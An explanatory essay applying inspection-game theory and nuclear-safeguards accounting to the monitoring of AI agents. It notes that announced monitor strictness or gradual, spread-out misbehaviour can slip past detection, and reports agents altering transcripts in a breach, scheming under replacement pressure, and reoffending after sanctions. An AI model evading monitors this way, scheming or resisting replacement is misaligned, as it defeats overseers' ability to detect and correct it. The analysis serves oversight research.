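In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler showed that an inspector can gain by announcing the inspection probabilities in advance. The argument depends on the inspector preferring honest conduct to a violation, even one that is caught.

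Suppose the inspector loses 1 from an uncaught violation and 1/2 from a caught one, while the violator's payoffs stay as before. In the equilibrium without an announcement, neither side can gain by changing its probabilities. The inspector still inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, but the violator now violates in that period with probability 2/3. The inspector loses 2/3 on average, and the chance of a violation in one of the two periods is 78%.

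Now suppose the inspector publicly commits to inspecting first with probability 1/3, using a random device that the violator can check. The violator earns 1/3 from either violating at once or waiting, so a slightly higher probability makes waiting strictly better. A violation then happens only when the inspection comes early and leaves the second period uninspected. The chance of a violation falls from 78% to about 33%, and the inspector's average loss falls from 2/3 to about 1/3. The violator earns the same as before.

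The commitment has to be binding. Once the violator has decided to wait, the inspector would rather save the inspection for the second period, and a violator who expected that would violate at once. The inspector also announces only the odds, because announcing the date would bring back the fixed schedule. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies the same principle to inspections that can raise false alarms.

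Announcing how strict a monitor is may deter an AI agent that fears being caught. But it won't deter an agent with nothing to lose, and a covert attacker could use the information to choose how mildly to misbehave to avoid detection.

### Accounting for plutonium

Nuclear safeguards are the most developed real example of an inspection game with an imperfect detector. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. It defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to build a bomb. Avenhaus (1984) expresses the agency's aims statistically as a high probability of detection and a short expected time to detection.

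Inspectors draw up a material balance for a plant over some period:

opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock.

Avenhaus and Jaech, in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, call the result of a material balance "material unaccounted for" and describe it as the signal of a diversion. If nobody has taken anything and every measurement is exact, the result is zero. In practice it is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error.

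In a large plant, these errors can exceed the amount inspectors need to detect. *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure* (Gupta, 1983) describes a simulated reprocessing plant that handles 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. The workshop assumed that measurements of incoming material could have a persistent error of about 1%, which is about 100 kg a year, or more than twelve significant quantities. Taking more measurements with the same instruments does not average this error away, just as collecting more data does not help overseers who are wrong about how often innocent agents are flagged.

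### Speed against sensitivity

Inspectors who close the books once a year may learn of a theft many months late. Closing them more often can shorten this delay, but it can also make a slow theft harder to detect.

Suppose inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm per year, and most of the error comes from measuring the stock. Each interim stock measurement is the closing stock of one balance and the opening stock of the next, so its error cancels when the inspectors add the balances. The balance for one month therefore has as much error as the balance for the whole year. To keep to 5% a year, each of twelve monthly tests can have a false-alarm chance of only about 0.4%. The table shows the chance of detecting a loss four times the standard deviation of a balance.

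| Loss | One yearly balance | Twelve monthly balances, tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, all in one month | 99%, at the end of the year | 91%, at the end of that month |
| Gradual, spread over the year | 99%, at the end of the year | About 12% |

Monthly balances detect the abrupt loss up to eleven months sooner than a yearly balance, but slightly less reliably. They miss most gradual losses, because a twelfth of the loss is too small to distinguish from each month's measurement error. Overseers face the same choice between judging an agent's sessions one at a time and judging its whole record.

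Gupta's workshop found this conflict in its simulations. Its most successful test compared each balance with a prediction from the earlier ones. The test detected more than 95% of 30 kg losses that occurred within 10 to 30 days. When the same amount disappeared over 40 to 200 days, it detected about 25% of losses with daily balances and 78% with ten-day balances.

Avenhaus and Zamir prove a stronger result about the yearly total, in a game where the inspector can choose any test with a fixed false-alarm rate and the plant's operator chooses how to spread a given diversion over the periods. If measurement errors follow a bell curve and the time of detection does not matter, the inspector's best test uses only the sum of the balances. The operator cannot change that sum by spreading the loss differently, but a test that gives some periods more weight is weaker against losses in the others.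 Interim balances are then useful only because they allow an earlier alarm.

### Page's test as a compromise

A test that adds up the balances but can raise an alarm at any time has some of both advantages. The workshop tried a modified version of Page's test, the CUSUM discussed earlier. The next table compares it with three other tests over 35 balances, for a loss of about 30 kg that begins at the 21st balance. The workshop kept the chance of a false alarm over the whole sequence near 5%.

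| Loss spread over | Errors in measuring flows | Total after 35 balances | Wald's test with restarts | Page's test | Comparison with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 balances | Small | 52% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| 10 balances | Small | 52% | 29% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 balances | About five times larger | 9% | 42% | 8% | 96% |
| 10 balances | About five times larger | 9% | 17% | 5% | 90% |

With accurate measurements, Page's test outperforms a test of the final total and can raise the alarm weeks earlier. The theorem still holds, because it concerns the worst way to spread a loss. Here the loss is concentrated in a few balances, and the final total also includes the measurement errors from all the others.

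When measurements of what enters and leaves the plant are poor, Page's test has a detection probability only slightly above its false-alarm rate. The compromise therefore depends on good measurements, and a workshop that had tested it only with accurate instruments would have recommended it too strongly.

The comparison with predictions looks best in every row, but it would miss a steady loss that runs from the first balance to the last. Tests that estimate an agent's innocent flag rate from past traffic have the same weakness. With the larger flow errors, a version of the comparison that tested only for increases caught 97% and 93% of the losses that began at the 21st balance, but only 23% and 10% of those that began at the first.

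### When a larger penalty leads to more misses

A violator who loses more when caught should violate less, but the inspector may also respond by raising fewer alarms. Avenhaus and Zamir calculated the stable outcome of a two-period game in which the operator loses *b* from any alarm, true or false, and gains 1 from an undetected diversion. The inspector loses 80% as much from an alarm as from an undetected diversion.

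| Cost of an alarm to the operator (*b*) | Chance that the operator diverts | Chance of a false alarm if the operator is honest | Share of diversions missed | Chance of an undetected diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 87% | 50% | 14% | 12% |
| 2 | 61% | 8% | 61% | 37% |
| 6 | 41% | 1.7% | 84% | 35% |

A fifteenfold increase in the penalty halves the number of diversions. But it nearly triples the chance of an undetected diversion, because the inspector expects fewer diversions and tolerates fewer false alarms. These payoffs are invented, and few inspectors would lose so much from an alarm. Still, overseers could make the same mistake if they relaxed a monitor because they thought their agents had too much to lose by misbehaving.

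An inspector can avoid this outcome by committing to a slightly stricter test than the stable one, because the operator then strictly prefers to behave honestly, as in Maschler's game. Avenhaus and Zamir also found that an inspector who values early detection more is quicker to raise an alarm in the first period, but the error rates and the chance of a diversion hardly change.

### Do AI agents weigh consequences?

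Deterrence in arms control depends on the consequences a state faces after its violation is exposed. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960) lists the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political response, and military measures that may go beyond restoring the earlier balance. A state also expects to deal with the same countries for decades, so a violation today can do it serious harm later.

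An AI agent may have no such future. Its session ends, it may remember nothing from the previous one, and its developer may replace the model within months. But the agent may care about what happens to other copies of itself. After the July breach, OpenAI withdrew a whole family of models. If an agent counts that loss as its own, it is far greater than the end of one session. The size of *C* therefore depends on the agent's goals, which overseers do not know.

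There is good theoretical reason to expect deterrence to work on scheming agents in particular. An agent that plans towards a distant goal has to stay in operation, and it has reason to act in secret only if it expects exposure to harm its interests. The agents that altered their transcripts in the July breach evidently took into account that they were being observed.

Experimental results are less encouraging. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of ten AI agents that could report one another for crimes such as theft and intimidation, with a sanction for each proven report. In one set of runs, the sanctioned agent committed another crime after 49 of 57 sanctions, typically within one simulated hour.

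The same project also has some evidence for deterrence. One agent, instructed to provoke conflict, committed about nine-tenths of the crimes in an earlier set of runs. The other agents committed 39 crimes without sanctions, 18 when reports were proven only some of the time, and 9 when a signed record made proof certain. This is what deterrence theory predicts, but the numbers are small, the runs varied widely, and all the agents used models from one family. Total crime was higher with sanctions because they did not deter the agent told to provoke conflict.

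Other experiments also suggest that agents respond to punishment differently from people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares language models with people in a game where players can punish one another. The models did not follow the human pattern, and how much they were punished in one round was almost unrelated to how much they punished others in the next.

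*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested two predictions of the deterrence condition more directly, on five older models. The first is that an agent facing replacement should scheme more, because it has less to lose. Pressure of this kind, such as a warning that failure would lead to replacement, raised the rate of scheming by only 2 to 8 percentage points. The second is that agents should scheme less when told that overseers are monitoring their actions, but three models schemed about five points more often. Differences of this size could partly be chance, and some models did weigh the risk of detection in their reasoning. But the announcement clearly did not have the effect it has in Maschler's game.

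Developers can also penalise a model during training, which changes its later behaviour whether or not the threat of a penalty deters it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reviews evidence that such penalties sometimes remove misbehaviour and sometimes only conceal it, depending partly on how accurate the detector is.

The evidence is too weak for overseers to choose a threshold on the assumption that their agents fear being caught. Overseers can block actions without assuming this. In eight of the simulated town's runs, a rule blocked all 124 attempted criminal actions before they took effect. Most of the attempts came from the agent that sanctions had failed to deter.
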